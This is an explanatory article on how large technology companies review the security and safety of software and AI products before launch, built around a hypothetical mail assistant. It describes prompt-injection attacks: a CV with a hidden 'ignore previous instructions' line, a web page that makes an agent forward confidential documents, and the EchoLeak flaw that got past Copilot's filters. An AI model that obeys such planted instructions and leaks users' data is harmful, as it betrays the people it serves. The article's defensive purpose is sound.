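# Security and safety review before launch: how large technology companies check their AI products

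## What is a pre-launch review, and why do AI products need more than ordinary software?

A pre-launch review is a set of checks that a software product must pass before the company releases it to users. Some checks cover security, including whether an outsider could break in, steal data or take control. Others cover harm more broadly, especially in AI products, which can hurt people even when nobody attacks the product. Large technology companies require these reviews for many of their products.

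Two groups share the work. The product team is the engineers and managers who build a product and are responsible for it after launch. The central team is a separate, company-wide group of specialists that sets requirements and checks whether products meet them.

A reviewer who discovers a weakness records it as a finding, with a severity and usually an owner and a deadline. A typical finding might be that the search function ignores file permissions, rated high severity and to be fixed before launch. Whether a finding delays anything depends on the company's release gates, the points at which a product may not proceed to users until it passes stated checks or someone grants an exception. As a simple example, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, requires every team that builds a product to go through an independent review with one of its application security engineers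 before launch.

### From the security push to continuous checking

The history of Microsoft's pre-launch reviews is well documented, mostly by Microsoft itself. In January 2002, as more homes went online and malicious software spread, the company launched an initiative called Trustworthy Computing. Its most visible early result was the "security push" on Windows, in which more than 8,500 engineers stopped their ordinary work for two months to search millions of lines of existing code for weaknesses. By July the effort had cost more than $100 million, according to an e-mail from Bill Gates, then the company's chairman, reported in *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* (Olavsrud, 2002).

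Lipner and Howard, who both worked on the programme at Microsoft, call the timing of the push a historical accident in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (2005). Windows Server 2003 and several other products were nearly complete when the company decided to act, so engineers had to fit work that belonged to every earlier stage, from design onwards, into a short period. Although a late push could not be the whole method, Lipner and Howard came to think it was worth keeping because it covers both the finished version of the software and old code that nobody has touched for years.

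Microsoft therefore spread the work out by turning the lessons of the push into the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a mandatory set of security practices that runs from design through release to the handling of flaws found later. Lipner dates the launch to July 2004 in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, and Microsoft gives the same year for the first mandate. The mandate seems to have taken hold gradually, since the March 2005 paper still describes the SDL as "becoming mandatory". It applied to any software that Microsoft expected to handle personal or sensitive information, run inside an organisation, or connect to a network, but not to stand-alone programs such as games for very young children. Howard told eWEEK, in an interview about the paper, that the mandate covered about 90 percent of the products Microsoft shipped.

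The release gate in this scheme was the Final Security Review, which Microsoft introduced in late 2002 and early 2003, shortly before it released Windows Server 2003. The central team carried it out two to six months before the software was complete, and Lipner and Howard write that it was meant to answer one question: "From a security viewpoint, is this software ready to deliver to ..." The product team first filled in a questionnaire and sat for an interview. Reviewers then checked whether the team had been right to reclassify as harmless any bugs it had first marked as security problems. They also checked whether newly reported attacks on similar software would work on the product. Major versions also needed a penetration test, an authorised attempt, within an agreed scope, to break into a system and document the weaknesses found.

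The review gave senior managers a picture of how well the software would stand up to attack. It was described as "not simply a pass/fail exercise", and nobody expected it to catch every remaining flaw. If reviewers found a pattern of weaknesses at that late stage, the right response was to return to an earlier phase and fix the cause, such as poor training or a tool that missed things, as well as the individual bugs.

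A review months before completion suits a product that ships every year or two, but not a cloud service that changes every day. In March 2024 Microsoft said it had adopted what it calls "continuous SDL" because its services now ship daily, sometimes several times a day. The company measures a product's security throughout development. Automated tools scan the code and pass their results to a compliance engine, which triggers action when there is a problem and stores the data used to judge that a team has met a requirement. Microsoft also updates its requirements, and in 2023 it added six, retired six and made major changes to 19.

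People are still involved in the process. Microsoft acknowledges that some controls may never be fully automatic, and it advises other firms to reserve human review for their most critical systems. It still describes mandatory checks and approvals in each of five phases (requirements, design, implementation, verification and release). After that, a new version goes first to the team that built it, then to all Microsoft employees, then to outside customers who have signed up for early releases, and finally to everyone else.

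### What AI changes

These practices were developed for software that does what its code specifies. In February 2026 Microsoft described "SDL for AI", which extends the lifecycle to products built on AI models, and argued that such products undermine several assumptions of the older process.

The deepest problem is that a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. It reads its developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it is given as one run of text, and predicts what should come next. In ordinary software, a programmer who writes a database query correctly can guarantee that the database will never treat what a user types into a form as a command. A language model offers no such guarantee, so an attacker can use prompt injection, which means placing text in an AI system's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. The injection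 is indirect when the attacker hides the text in a document, e-mail or web page that the system will later read.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system. Developers can train a model to give less weight to such instructions, or mark outside text so that the model can more easily distinguish it. Both measures help, but David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix the vulnerability, and advises against using a language model where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. This makes review harder, because a review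 process works best with flaws that someone can fix and mark as resolved.

How much damage an injection does depends on what the system can do. In a chatbot, a successful injection produces a bad answer. Agents are AI systems that also take actions through tools, such as sending mail or browsing, so an injection may lead them to carry out the attacker's wishes. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body, notes that "agent" has no settled definition and gives a working one: a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes agents similarly and lists memory, a computer interface and web browsers among their tools.

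Microsoft notes in its guidance on AI threat modelling that the same input can also produce different outputs each time, so reviewers have to consider a range of likely behaviour, including rare and severe cases. A tester who sees an attack fail once therefore has little evidence that it will keep failing. Scale adds to the problem, because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions can happen thousands of times a day in a service used worldwide.

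Many AI systems also keep information from one session to the next. Microsoft warns that this stored memory can leak sensitive data or that an attacker can plant something in it. The Frontier Model Forum describes a slower version of the problem, in which an agent picks up false information and goes on acting on it long after the original source has gone. A test that starts with an empty memory every time would miss this.

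Finally, an AI product may change within a few months of passing review. Developers update the underlying model and connect new tools, which changes the agent's behaviour. Microsoft says that these changes outpace traditional review and leave less time to observe long-term effects. An approval for an AI product therefore becomes outdated faster than one for ordinary software, even when the product team has not changed its own code.

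Microsoft says AI systems differ from ordinary software because they "collapse" trust boundaries, the places in a system where data or commands pass between parts that are trusted to different degrees. This is true of the text inside a prompt but too strong for the system as a whole, because ordinary code around the model can still block it from sending a message or opening a file, whatever the model has read. Both David C and the Frontier Model Forum recommend such limits.

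SDL for AI covers six areas. In threat modelling, teams work out what could go wrong in a system that contains a model, and what they will do about it. Observability means recording enough of the system's activity for staff to notice and reconstruct an attack. Memory protections guard sensitive data that the system keeps. Agent identity and role-based access control give each agent its own identity and only the permissions its role requires. Model publishing is a process for releasing models and managing them afterwards. Shutdown mechanisms let staff stop a system safely when conditions turn bad.

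A scenario in a follow-up post from Microsoft illustrates why observability matters. An e-mail agent asks a research agent to look something up. The research agent fetches a web page that contains hidden instructions and passes the contents back, and the e-mail agent forwards confidential documents to a stranger. Ordinary monitoring detects no problem because no component has crashed or returned an error. Microsoft advises making observability a condition of release, but does not say that it holds back its own products when they lack it.

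In its February announcement, Microsoft gave each area a single line and promised detailed guidance in the following months. By September, its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) listed updated SDL practices for threat modelling, agent identity, access control, memory, logging and shutdown. Of the original six areas, only model publishing is missing from that list.

### The mail assistant and its route to launch

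The mail assistant, a hypothetical product, is an agent that reads a user's mail, searches company files and sends replies. It is hard to make safe because anyone can add text to the model's input by emailing the user. A stranger's message could contain hidden instructions to find the latest sales contracts and email them to an outside address, and the assistant would have all the permissions it needs to comply.

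The Frontier Model Forum uses a very similar case to illustrate what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The attack fails if any one of the three is removed, but the mail assistant needs all of them to be very useful. A version that reads only messages from known senders, or writes only to approved addresses, would be safer, but customers would find the restrictions annoying.

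*EchoLeak* (2025) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work, that allowed an outsider's e-mail to make the assistant leak sensitive data without the user clicking anything. The security firm Aim Labs found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft, and there was no sign that attackers had used it before its disclosure in June 2025. The attack got past Copilot's existing filters against prompt injection.

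The mail assistant could do harm with no attacker involved, too, for instance by sending a confident and wrong reply in its user's name. Its route to launch has six steps:

1. At intake, the product team describes what the assistant does and whom it affects, and the answers determine how much review it needs.
2. In the design review, engineers examine the plan for weaknesses in how the mailbox, the file search, the model and the sending function fit together.
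3. In code and penetration testing, automated tools scan the code for known kinds of flaw and testers try to break into the working system.
4. In red teaming, specialists act as attackers or careless users to find harmful or insecure behaviour, for example by sending the assistant e-mails with hidden instructions.
5. In the responsible-use review, reviewers look for harm to people from the assistant's ordinary use or misuse, as distinct from break-ins.
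6. At the decision, someone with the authority to do so weighs the findings that remain and ships the assistant, delays it or accepts a known risk on the record.

No company follows exactly this list. AWS offers its teams design reviews, code scanning and penetration testing, then finishes with a security review in which the reviewer can make "a go or no-go decision" on each release. The same rule appears on a standing AWS page. Microsoft divides its work on AI risks into map, measure, manage and release, and repeats the first three after launch. Two companies may also use the same name for different things or run the same check at different points, so comparing their labels is a poor way to judge which one checks more thoroughly.

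Most of the public evidence about these reviews comes from the companies that run them, which have products to sell. The AWS description, for example, is a blog post by Chris Betz, its chief information security officer, about the strength of its security culture. Such documents are decent evidence of what a company requires on paper, but much weaker evidence of how strictly it enforces those requirements or how often a review has stopped a product that managers badly wanted to ship. Outsiders have had trouble finding this out. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already in use, found distinct shortcomings in what developers disclose about safety.

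## Which checks belong to the product team, and which to the central team?

The engineers who build the mail assistant could do most of its six review steps. They know how the file search handles permissions and which shortcuts they took to meet a deadline. But they want to launch, and few have much practice breaking into software. A central team has that practice and less reason to hurry, but it must learn the product from documents while many other products wait. AWS, Google and Microsoft all split the work between the two groups, but in different ways.

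### AWS: a Guardian first, then an independent engineer

At AWS, the product team owns the security of what it builds. The central team helps developers with guidance, tools and threat modelling before it reviews the product. Developers called Security Guardians work between the two groups. Many other companies use the term "security champion" for a product team member whom the company trains to do early security work and deal with the central team. Guardians are volunteers and keep their ordinary jobs.

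A Guardian's work starts at the design stage, with the threat model. Later the Guardian makes sure that the team builds the protections the threat model called for, and takes part in the security scans. When the team is ready to submit its product for review, the Guardian makes the first evaluation and confirms the quality and completeness of five things:

- the new service's resources
- the design documents
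- the threat model
- the findings from automated tools
- the product's readiness for a penetration test

For the mail assistant, a Guardian might notice that the threat model covers stolen passwords but not e-mails with hidden instructions, and send the model back before a reviewer spends time on it. An application security engineer from the central team then does the final pre-launch review and works with the Guardian until the product team has resolved the findings. The engineer also gives feedback on the Guardian's work through the review tool.

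The Guardian helps prepare for the independent review but does not replace it. AWS recommends the same arrangement to its customers. *SEC11-BP08 Build a program that embeds security ownership in workload teams* advises them to let product teams make security decisions but to have the security team validate those decisions in a review. The same page rates the risk of having no such programme as "Low", which is odd given the large benefits AWS attributes to its own.

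Teams that own security also have to schedule time for it. Laura Grit, a senior AWS engineer, explains in AWS's *Who Owns What?* that when teams first estimate how long a feature will take, they include time to fix whatever the review finds. The division of labour continues after launch. When a severe flaw was discovered in late 2021 in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, the security organisation provided data on which machines were affected, helped to send urgent tickets to the teams that ran them, and tracked progress, while the product teams did the patching. A few engineers tried the instructions themselves before the tickets went out, because spending an extra half-hour on this saved hundreds of teams from asking the same questions.

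### Why central teams run out of time

AWS created the Guardians because its product teams grew faster than its security team, until there were more products than the reviewers could check. AWS also found that security specialists take much longer to hire than people in other technical jobs.

A team that fully reviews every launch can quickly fall behind. Suppose a company launches 1,200 products and features a year, a full review takes 20 hours, and each of ten reviewers can spend 1,200 hours a year on reviews. The launches need 24,000 hours of work, but the reviewers have only 12,000. At the end of the year, 600 launches are still waiting, which is a full year's work for the whole team. Hiring ten more reviewers would close the gap, but if launches grow by a fifth every year, the company will need four more reviewers the next year and five more the year after.

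Now suppose a champion prepares every launch, and the central team reserves the full 20-hour review for the 300 riskiest. The other 900 take six hours each because they arrive well prepared. The total is 11,400 hours, which ten reviewers can just manage. The plan works only if intake sorts the launches correctly.

Relying on champions still takes many hours of staff time, however. AWS's 2024 follow-up, *How to build a Security Guardians program to distribute security ownership*, puts a Guardian's general security work at an average of 3.5 hours a month, and each application security review at about four hours. If the invented company has 200 champions who do that much general work, and one of them spends four hours reviewing each of the 1,200 launches, the total is about 13,200 hours a year. That is more than the ten central reviewers have, so most of the work has moved to people whose managers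 judge them mainly on other things.

### What the AWS figures can and cannot show

AWS reported that with the Guardians, security reviews produced 22.5 percent fewer medium and high severity findings, and reviewing a new service or feature took about 26.9 percent less time. The aggregator entry *How AWS built the Security Guardians program* (AWS News, 2023) dates the post to 18 August 2023, so the figures are more than three years old and come from before most companies were launching agents. The follow-up repeats the review-time figure and specifies that it applies "when a Security Guardian was involved".

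That wording suggests that AWS compared reviews with a Guardian to reviews without one. If so, self-selection could explain much of the difference. Suppose teams that care about security average eight serious findings per review, other teams average ten, and all the Guardians come from the careful teams. The comparison would show 20 percent fewer findings, close to what AWS reported, even if the Guardians had no effect.

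This is a real possibility at AWS, which started the programme with people its reviewers already knew were interested in security. The company also suggests that others might begin with a team that already takes security seriously. The bias could also run in the opposite direction, since AWS names teams with high-risk products as good candidates, and those teams would probably have more findings than average. Without knowing which teams took part, outsiders can't tell which effect was larger.

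Comparing the same teams before and after they got a Guardian would address self-selection, but the result would also reflect anything else that changed in the meantime, such as better scanning tools. Reviewers may find fewer problems because the product is better or because they trust the Guardian and look less closely, and either could also make the review shorter. AWS gives no starting numbers, period or count of reviews, and it does not say whether "time" means hours of work or days in the queue.

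A company could test this by randomly choosing which of the teams that volunteer get a Guardian first, then comparing the flaws found in each group, including those outsiders find after launch. Until someone does this, the AWS figures are weak evidence. Reviews probably do go faster when the paperwork is complete, but the size of the effect is unknown.

### What champions say about the job

Product teams have their own complaints about central reviewers. Beckers, Martin and Ozmore (2019), in *Putting a Face to Software Security Champions*, quote a product manager who compares security people to "helicopter parents" who fly in, tell everyone to do things differently and fly off again. A security champion stays with the team and can help it deal with the reviewers' requests. *Care and Feeding of Your Security Champion* (2021) argues that agile teams, which build software in short cycles, need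 someone to speak up for security work because it often gets neglected when nobody gives it priority or developers do not see its relevance.

Appointing that person does not guarantee uniform security practice across teams. Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues (2023), in *Security Champions Without Support*, followed five development teams at a large e-commerce company after it appointed champions. They used a standard maturity model to measure how far each team adopted secure practices, and held 15 interviews with champions and developers. Adoption varied widely between the teams. The champions differed in security knowledge and in commitment to the role, but they agreed that the company's security experts and management gave them too little support. Five teams at one company cannot show how common this is, and the study had no teams without champions for comparison, so it cannot show whether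 appointing one helped.

The job also varies from person to person. *Facilitating Security Champions in software projects*, based on a survey of 73 champions and 11 interviews at a large Norwegian software house, found notable differences in the champions' motivations. A central team that receives work from 73 champions cannot assume that they all check it in the same way. AWS tries to limit this variation with training and a runbook that lists what a Guardian should do in each review.

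Relying on volunteers can also leave some teams without a champion. In OWASP's *Security Champions Guide*, a handbook from a software security non-profit, one contributor describes a voluntary scheme that built a strong core of people but left out some development teams. The organisation had to add an incentive for teams to have a champion. The teams without volunteers may well be the ones that need a champion most. AWS says its Guardians work in each of its small product teams. To keep them, it gives out awards and coloured belts for experience, and sends senior leaders a quarterly newsletter on what the Guardians under them have done.

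### Google: a central team, champions and two exceptions

Google has addressed champions' need for support partly by giving the role to people with more authority. In *Understanding Roles and Responsibilities*, a chapter of a book by Google staff from around 2020, Adkins, Vesuna and colleagues write that a champion at Google is at first a respected senior engineer. As the product becomes more complex, the role passes to a director or vice president, who, unlike a developer volunteering a few hours a month, can find staff for security work and decide whether a fix should delay a launch.

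The central security organisation is a peer of product engineering, under its own vice president. Adkins and colleagues explain that this makes security an ally of the engineers while leaving it independent enough to raise problems. They list three signs that a company has put its security team in the wrong place:

- The team cannot raise serious issues because the company gives launches too much priority.
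- Product teams see it as a gate in their way and get round it with "silent launches", which means releasing something without going through the security team.
- Missing documentation or lack of access to the code slows its work down.

Silent launches are a particular problem because they don't appear in the review records. A company could report that every product it reviewed had passed, even though the riskiest ones were never reviewed. Silent launches are also easy when an AI product is already on the market. If the mail assistant's team connects it to a new payment tool, users may see only a small update, but a hidden instruction could now do much more damage.

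Google's central team does reviews and audits, sets standards for the whole company, and builds shared tools. Adkins and colleagues explain why it should not do more than that, using the example of a company with six products, each behind 20 firewalls (filters that control network traffic). If the central team configures all 120 firewalls, its staff have to understand six products in detail, and mistakes or delays follow. They suggest that the central team instead run an automated system that checks and applies changes that product teams propose. They would still leave some work to specialists, and their main example is encryption, where a developer's home-made solution is likely to be unsafe.

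Android and Chrome, by contrast, each have a security team inside the product organisation that sets the product's standards and runs its security reviews. *Case Study*, by Tabriz, Landers and Blankinship, describes how the Chrome team came about. When Google launched the browser in 2008, it had no dedicated security team and relied on advice from the central team, outside vendors and whatever expertise its own engineers had. Several critical flaws came to light within two weeks. A year later Google set up a dedicated team of new hires and people from the central team.

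In 2010 Google began paying outsiders who reported flaws in Chrome, and it received many reports. The browser had few engineers, and they did not yet know all of the code, part of which came from another project, so the security team learned it and fixed many of the flaws itself. Tabriz and colleagues think this improved the team, because security staff who only report bugs can forget how hard it is to avoid writing them. Working on the code also let the team take on long projects that a visiting reviewer could have recommended but would probably not have stayed to build. In 2012 it began work on Site Isolation, which separates websites inside the browser so that a malicious one cannot steal data from another. The team expected to finish in a year, but the project took more than five.

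Google Cloud has moved in the same direction. Mulholland (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, writes that its security engineers work inside product teams and build threat models with developers at the design stage. He describes their task as finding ways to ship secure software while keeping up the pace of releases. These aims are usually compatible, but security engineers responsible for both have less freedom to insist on a delay than those responsible only for security.

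### Microsoft: two chains of responsibility

Microsoft has separate structures for overseeing responsible AI and security in its AI products. The Responsible AI Council, led by president Brad Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott, heads the responsible AI structure and holds quarterly oversight meetings. Its members are corporate vice presidents from all areas of the business, according to Microsoft's 2026 transparency report. Leaders in each division put policy changes into practice, and champions in the product groups help with the daily work. The Office of Responsible AI, a central team, guides product teams whose AI could seriously affect people's rights, safety or opportunities. Microsoft's responsible AI leaders also meet regularly with a committee of the board.

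The teams divide testing in a similar way. Product teams follow central guidance to assess the basic risks of their own products and how well their safeguards work. Central teams add AI red team attacks and systematic measurement for products with a high potential impact. Microsoft counts generative AI among these.

Microsoft has limited capacity for central testing. The company says it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products before release between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. It also says its AI red team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025, about two a week. Even if each operation covered several products, most releases must have gone out without an attack by that team, relying instead on the product team's tests and the central team's other checks.

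The security structure dates from 2024, when Microsoft announced deputy chief information security officers for its main security functions and all its engineering divisions (*Securing our future*, 2024). Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, describes the structure as part of Microsoft's response to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal body which had examined a 2023 break-in and blamed a company culture that put releasing products ahead of security. The deputies form a council responsible for the company's cyber risk, defence and compliance. There were 13 at first, and SecurityWeek's *CISO Conversations* later counted 14. Microsoft added three posts in 2025, including one for suppliers, according to its *November 2025 SFI Progress Report*.

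The deputies act as chief security officers for their own areas. Each reports to the global security chief, Igor Tsyganskiy, and those responsible for a product also report to the executive who runs it. Mark Russinovich, the deputy for the Azure cloud business, told SecurityWeek that no single person could know all of Microsoft's products well enough, because some decisions about risk need deep expertise and long conversations with the engineers. His team identifies security risks in Azure and looks for lasting fixes.

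Russinovich is also Azure's chief technology officer, and Igor Sakhnov, the deputy for identity systems, leads engineering in that same area. Both know their products very well, but they partly oversee themselves, because they help decide what gets built and then judge whether it is secure enough.

Yonatan Zunger's role is different because it covers AI across the whole company. In a 2025 interview with Microsoft's security blog, he described six areas of work, including research, incident response, and evaluation and review. He said his team thoroughly tests and vets every piece of generative AI software that Microsoft releases. With about ten releases a day, the review must be much lighter for most products than for the few that get a red-team operation.

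Zunger also warned against treating security, privacy and safety separately. The security team may think a problem belongs to the privacy team, while the privacy team thinks the reverse, and then nobody fixes it. The mail assistant could well have this problem at Microsoft, where it might concern the deputies for Microsoft 365 and for AI as well as the Office of Responsible AI. A central list of risks with a named owner for each would help. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), a progress report from July, mentions a "centralized risk register" and says that accountability runs through the deputies.

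### Independence against knowledge of the product

The three companies agree that the product team should be responsible for its product's security, and differ mainly in how independent the reviewers are of that team. AWS keeps the final reviewer outside the product team and has its security teams report directly to the chief executive. Google does much the same for most products but lets the Android and Chrome teams review their own. Microsoft's deputies report to two managers, one on the product side and one on the central security side.

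Adkins and colleagues say that there is no right or wrong place in the hierarchy for a head of security, and the published accounts contain no figures showing which arrangement catches more flaws. Chrome's history is the best evidence for keeping security staff close to the product team, but the account comes from Google staff, and few products could afford a large permanent security team like Chrome's. The main evidence for independence is the review board's criticism of Microsoft as a company where the wish to ship had too much influence. That is a problem of culture, which a new reporting line does not necessarily change. Microsoft has therefore also worked on incentives, and since 2024 has linked its senior leaders' pay to security.

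Independence is probably harder to add later than product knowledge. A central reviewer can learn a product, given time and access to the code, but a champion who objects to a launch still reports to the same manager afterwards. It therefore makes sense to assign independent people to the checks where the product team has most to gain from a favourable answer, and to leave the product team the work that depends on detailed knowledge. Microsoft did something like this in a later reorganisation. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names New Operating CISOs in Strategic Move to Strengthen Cyberdefense* reports that the company placed two new operating security chiefs under Tsyganskiy but kept its red teams reporting directly to him.

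For the mail assistant, the product team would write the threat model, run the scans, test for everyday mistakes such as replying to the wrong person, and fix the problems it finds. The central team would check the threat model against attacks it has seen on other products and send the hostile e-mails itself. It would also confirm that the fixes work, because a product team three days from launch is not a good judge of its own fixes.

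## How does a project enter review, and who sorts the risky from the routine?

A central team that reserves its long reviews for the riskiest launches has to identify those launches before anyone has examined them closely. It usually relies on a form in which the product team describes what it is building. Written rules, often built into software, turn the answers into a risk level, which determines the requirements the product must meet and whether a specialist looks at it. Mistakes at this stage tend to last because reviewers have little reason to look for flaws in a product that the company has already classed as routine.

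### From a form to a risk level

Under Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rulebook for AI products, a team first establishes whether it is building a model, a platform service for developers or an application, and whether the product has a capability or use that calls for extra assessment. An employee answers a few factual questions, and software then assigns the requirements for the project's risk level. Core requirements apply to every product of the same type, while scenario requirements apply only in specific cases, such as agents, frontier models or emotionally sensitive conversations. The mail assistant would get the core requirements for applications plus those for agents.

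Factual questions suit non-specialists. An engineer may not know whether a product is "high risk" but does know whether it can send e-mail, and a reviewer can check that answer against the product's code and permissions. Microsoft updated its sorting rules in the year to June 2026 and added quality checks to confirm that each assessment fits the release. It does not disclose how often those checks change a risk level.

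Products that could seriously affect someone's life, safety or rights also go to Microsoft's Sensitive Uses team. The team received more than 450 cases that year, nearly a quarter of all those it has handled since 2019. Just over 30 percent, about 140, involved agents or similar products. Microsoft assessed nearly 2,500 generative AI releases, and about 30 percent of those, roughly 750, were also agents. Even if all 140 cases were separate releases, only about one agent release in five went to the team, so being an agent does not seem to be enough on its own to send a release there.

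At Google, product teams request a design review from the central team through an ordinary ticketing system, according to Adkins and colleagues. More detail is public about the Chrome browser, where all launches and major changes go through security review. Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser, describes the steps in *Chrome Security Reviews*. The product team files a launch entry with a design document that reviewers can comment on, and fills in a questionnaire. The system then opens a ticket and automatically assigns a security reviewer. Some changes need up to three reviews by different teams, and Chromium advises linking them so that the reviewers can consult each other. Teams with a large or difficult project can also ask for informal comments well before filing.

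Chrome's automation therefore chooses the reviewer, while Microsoft's also determines how much review a product gets. Chromium's *Web Platform Security Questionnaire* covers new features that websites can use, and a single "yes" means the feature needs a security review. The questions include whether the feature lets data pass between different websites and whether it adds a new way of measuring time, which attackers can use to infer secrets.

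Google has used more elaborate forms with its suppliers for at least ten years. Google's *Scalable vendor security reviews* (2016) describes "self-adapting" questionnaires, which the company built because it was assessing hundreds of suppliers a year. The questionnaires automated much of the early information gathering and sorting, and included tips that suppliers used to improve their own security. On higher-risk supplier projects, Google's security team follows the questionnaire by asking for access to a test version of the system for hands-on testing.

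### Scoring the mail assistant

Microsoft does not publish the rules that turn answers into a risk level, and Chromium's single-yes rule covers only web features. GitLab, a much smaller company that makes tools for software developers, has published a full scoring system. Its *Security Review Framework* is a draft that the company is still trying out, but it is detailed enough for a reader to work through an example by hand.

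A product team starts by answering 12 yes-or-no questions. Five of them concern matters such as personal data, login systems and outside services, and a "yes" to any of these brings in the secure design team. A "yes" to any of the other seven brings in the infrastructure team. The mail assistant handles personal data, so it goes at least to the secure design team. The product team then answers five more questions, which are scored. The table shows two ways of answering them.

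| Question | Cautious answer | Points | Favourable answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Reads personal data directly | 4 | Reads personal data directly | 4 |
| Exposure | Open to all logged-in users | 4 | Widely used, but behind role permissions | 3 |
| Architecture | Connects to services outside the application's trust boundary | 3 | Adds a feature inside the trust boundary | 2 |
| Complexity | New feature | 3 | Improvement to an existing feature | 2 |
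| Publicity | Major announcement | 3 | Quiet launch | 0 |
| **Total** | | **17** | | **11** |

GitLab rates 15 points or more as critical, 12 to 14 as high, 8 to 11 as medium and anything lower as low. High and critical features go into the central team's queue. For medium and low features, the product team does its own review, using a checklist and automated scans. Specialists therefore do threat modelling, code review and a penetration test only if the answers are cautious enough to produce a score of 12 or more.

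The product team could defend every answer in the favourable column. The assistant does improve an existing mail program, and administrators may well control who can use it. The favourable answers also save a lot of time. By GitLab's initial estimates, a critical review takes 30 days if its design, code and final stages run one after another at ten days each, compared with five days for the medium-risk checklist. A team that understates its risk saves that time immediately, while any harm comes later and mostly to other people. This can distort the results even if nobody lies, because engineers who have spent months on a product tend to think about its intended use and may not see how someone could abuse it.

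Teams are less able to understate a product's risk when the form asks factual questions and takes some answers from the product's own records. If the software reads the list of permissions directly, the team cannot forget to mention that the assistant sends mail. A company can also make the heavier review faster, so that teams gain less by avoiding it.

Adding up points also works badly for agents, because it can miss a dangerous combination such as the "lethal trifecta". GitLab gives four points for direct access to personal data and three for processing untrusted data, but these are alternative answers to the same question, so a feature that does both scores only four. No question covers whether the feature can take actions by itself. A better rule would send certain combinations to a specialist whatever the total. GitLab does flag a feature for its data security team if it scores four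 points for personal data. But the flag is a label on a review request, and a feature with a medium score does not generate a request.

Microsoft has put Copilot Cowork, a real product much like the mail assistant, through intake. Copilot Cowork carries out tasks across a user's Microsoft 365 account, including sending e-mails with attachments. It qualified for a Sensitive Use review because it can act. The Sensitive Uses team, working with the AI red team, identified its key risks as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety rules), indirect prompt injection, harmful content and unreliable behaviour. The product team then built its own tests for those risks.

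### How many risky launches get through

Suppose a company has 10,000 launches a year, of which 200 are high-risk, and its intake process catches 95 percent of those. It sends 190 to specialists and lets 10 through as routine. If it also mistakenly flags 5 percent of the 9,800 harmless launches, that adds 490 cases, so the specialists have 680 to review.

Catching more of the risky launches takes more of the specialists' time. A stricter rule might catch 99 percent of risky launches but wrongly flag 20 percent of routine ones. It would miss only 2 risky launches but send the specialists 2,158 cases, more than three times as many as the looser rule.

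A 95 percent accuracy figure for the company's original process would be true but not very informative, because a process that labelled every launch routine would be 98 percent accurate and still miss all 200 risky launches.

Checking a random sample of the routine cases can easily miss the high-risk ones. In this example, the routine pile contains 9,320 launches, and only 10 of them are high-risk. An auditor who picks 500 at random has about a 58 percent chance of finding none of the 10, and could easily conclude that the process was working perfectly. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the auditor would need to examine about 2,400. It makes more sense to pick cases that scored just below a threshold, or to compare the forms with what the products can do.

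The 95 percent figure also depends on teams filling in the forms candidly. If 40 of the 200 high-risk teams understate their risks, and intake catches only half of those, it misses 20. At the 95 percent rate, it also misses 8 of the 160 teams that answered candidly, for a total of 28.

A high-risk launch that the sorting misses still gets the checks that every product gets, such as automated scans, so many of these launches will probably do no serious harm. People miss cases too, because anyone who reads thousands of forms a year will read some badly. A company needs to know how many high-risk launches human and automated sorting each miss to choose sensibly between them. Neither Microsoft nor Meta, which has gone furthest in public with automated review, has published that figure in its accounts of the process.

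### Changes that send a product back

A product's risk level can become wrong after launch. The most explicit public list of changes that matter applies to Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, set it out in its *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020). Meta must carry out a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice that uses people's information. If the change presents a "material risk", Meta must also write a fuller report. The FTC's examples include:

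- a completely new product that has never had a privacy review
- a material change in how Meta collects, uses or shares information
- a product directed to minors
- a product that involves health, financial, biometric or similarly sensitive information

The next table applies this list and GitLab's questions to four possible changes to the mail assistant.

| Change | Example | Why the old review may not hold | Published rule that fits |
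|---|---|---|---|
| New data source | It can search medical leave records | A hidden instruction could expose more sensitive facts | FTC: health information |
| New audience | Schools can buy it | Children may trust a wrong or harmful reply | FTC: products directed to minors |
| New tool | It can book travel through an outside firm | A hidden instruction could cost the user money | GitLab: third-party services |
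| New model | A newer model replaces the old one | The earlier test results describe a different model | Not named in either list |

The gap for new models is serious because the model can change while the product team's own code stays the same. A review that starts only when someone remembers to fill in a form is likely to miss such a change. The company could instead record which model version each product uses and reopen the review automatically when that version changes.

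Changes to a connected product can also create risks. Meta promised parents that children using Messenger Kids could communicate only with contacts the parents had approved. According to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, starting in November 2018 a coding error allowed users of the main Messenger app to add other people to video calls with those children. The safeguards in Messenger Kids did not work with the feature for adding people to calls. Meta fixed the problem in January 2019, but a similar one appeared in May and lasted until July. An intake form about the main Messenger app would have caught this only if it covered other products that connect to the app.

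### The orders behind Meta's reviews

Meta's privacy review is unusual because a regulator requires it. In 2012 Meta, then called Facebook, settled FTC charges that it had misled users about who could see their information, and agreed to run a privacy programme that outsiders would assess. In 2019 the US government alleged that the company had broken that agreement. The company paid $5 billion and accepted a stricter order, which the FTC issued in 2020.

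The order also requires Meta to record the outcome of each review, such as approval, conditional approval or rejection. For a material risk, Meta must also list any other safeguards it knew of but did not use, and explain why. Every quarter, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and an independent assessor receive these reports and a list of all the privacy decisions. Zuckerberg must certify that the company is complying, which exposes him personally to civil and criminal penalties, according to an FTC fact sheet.

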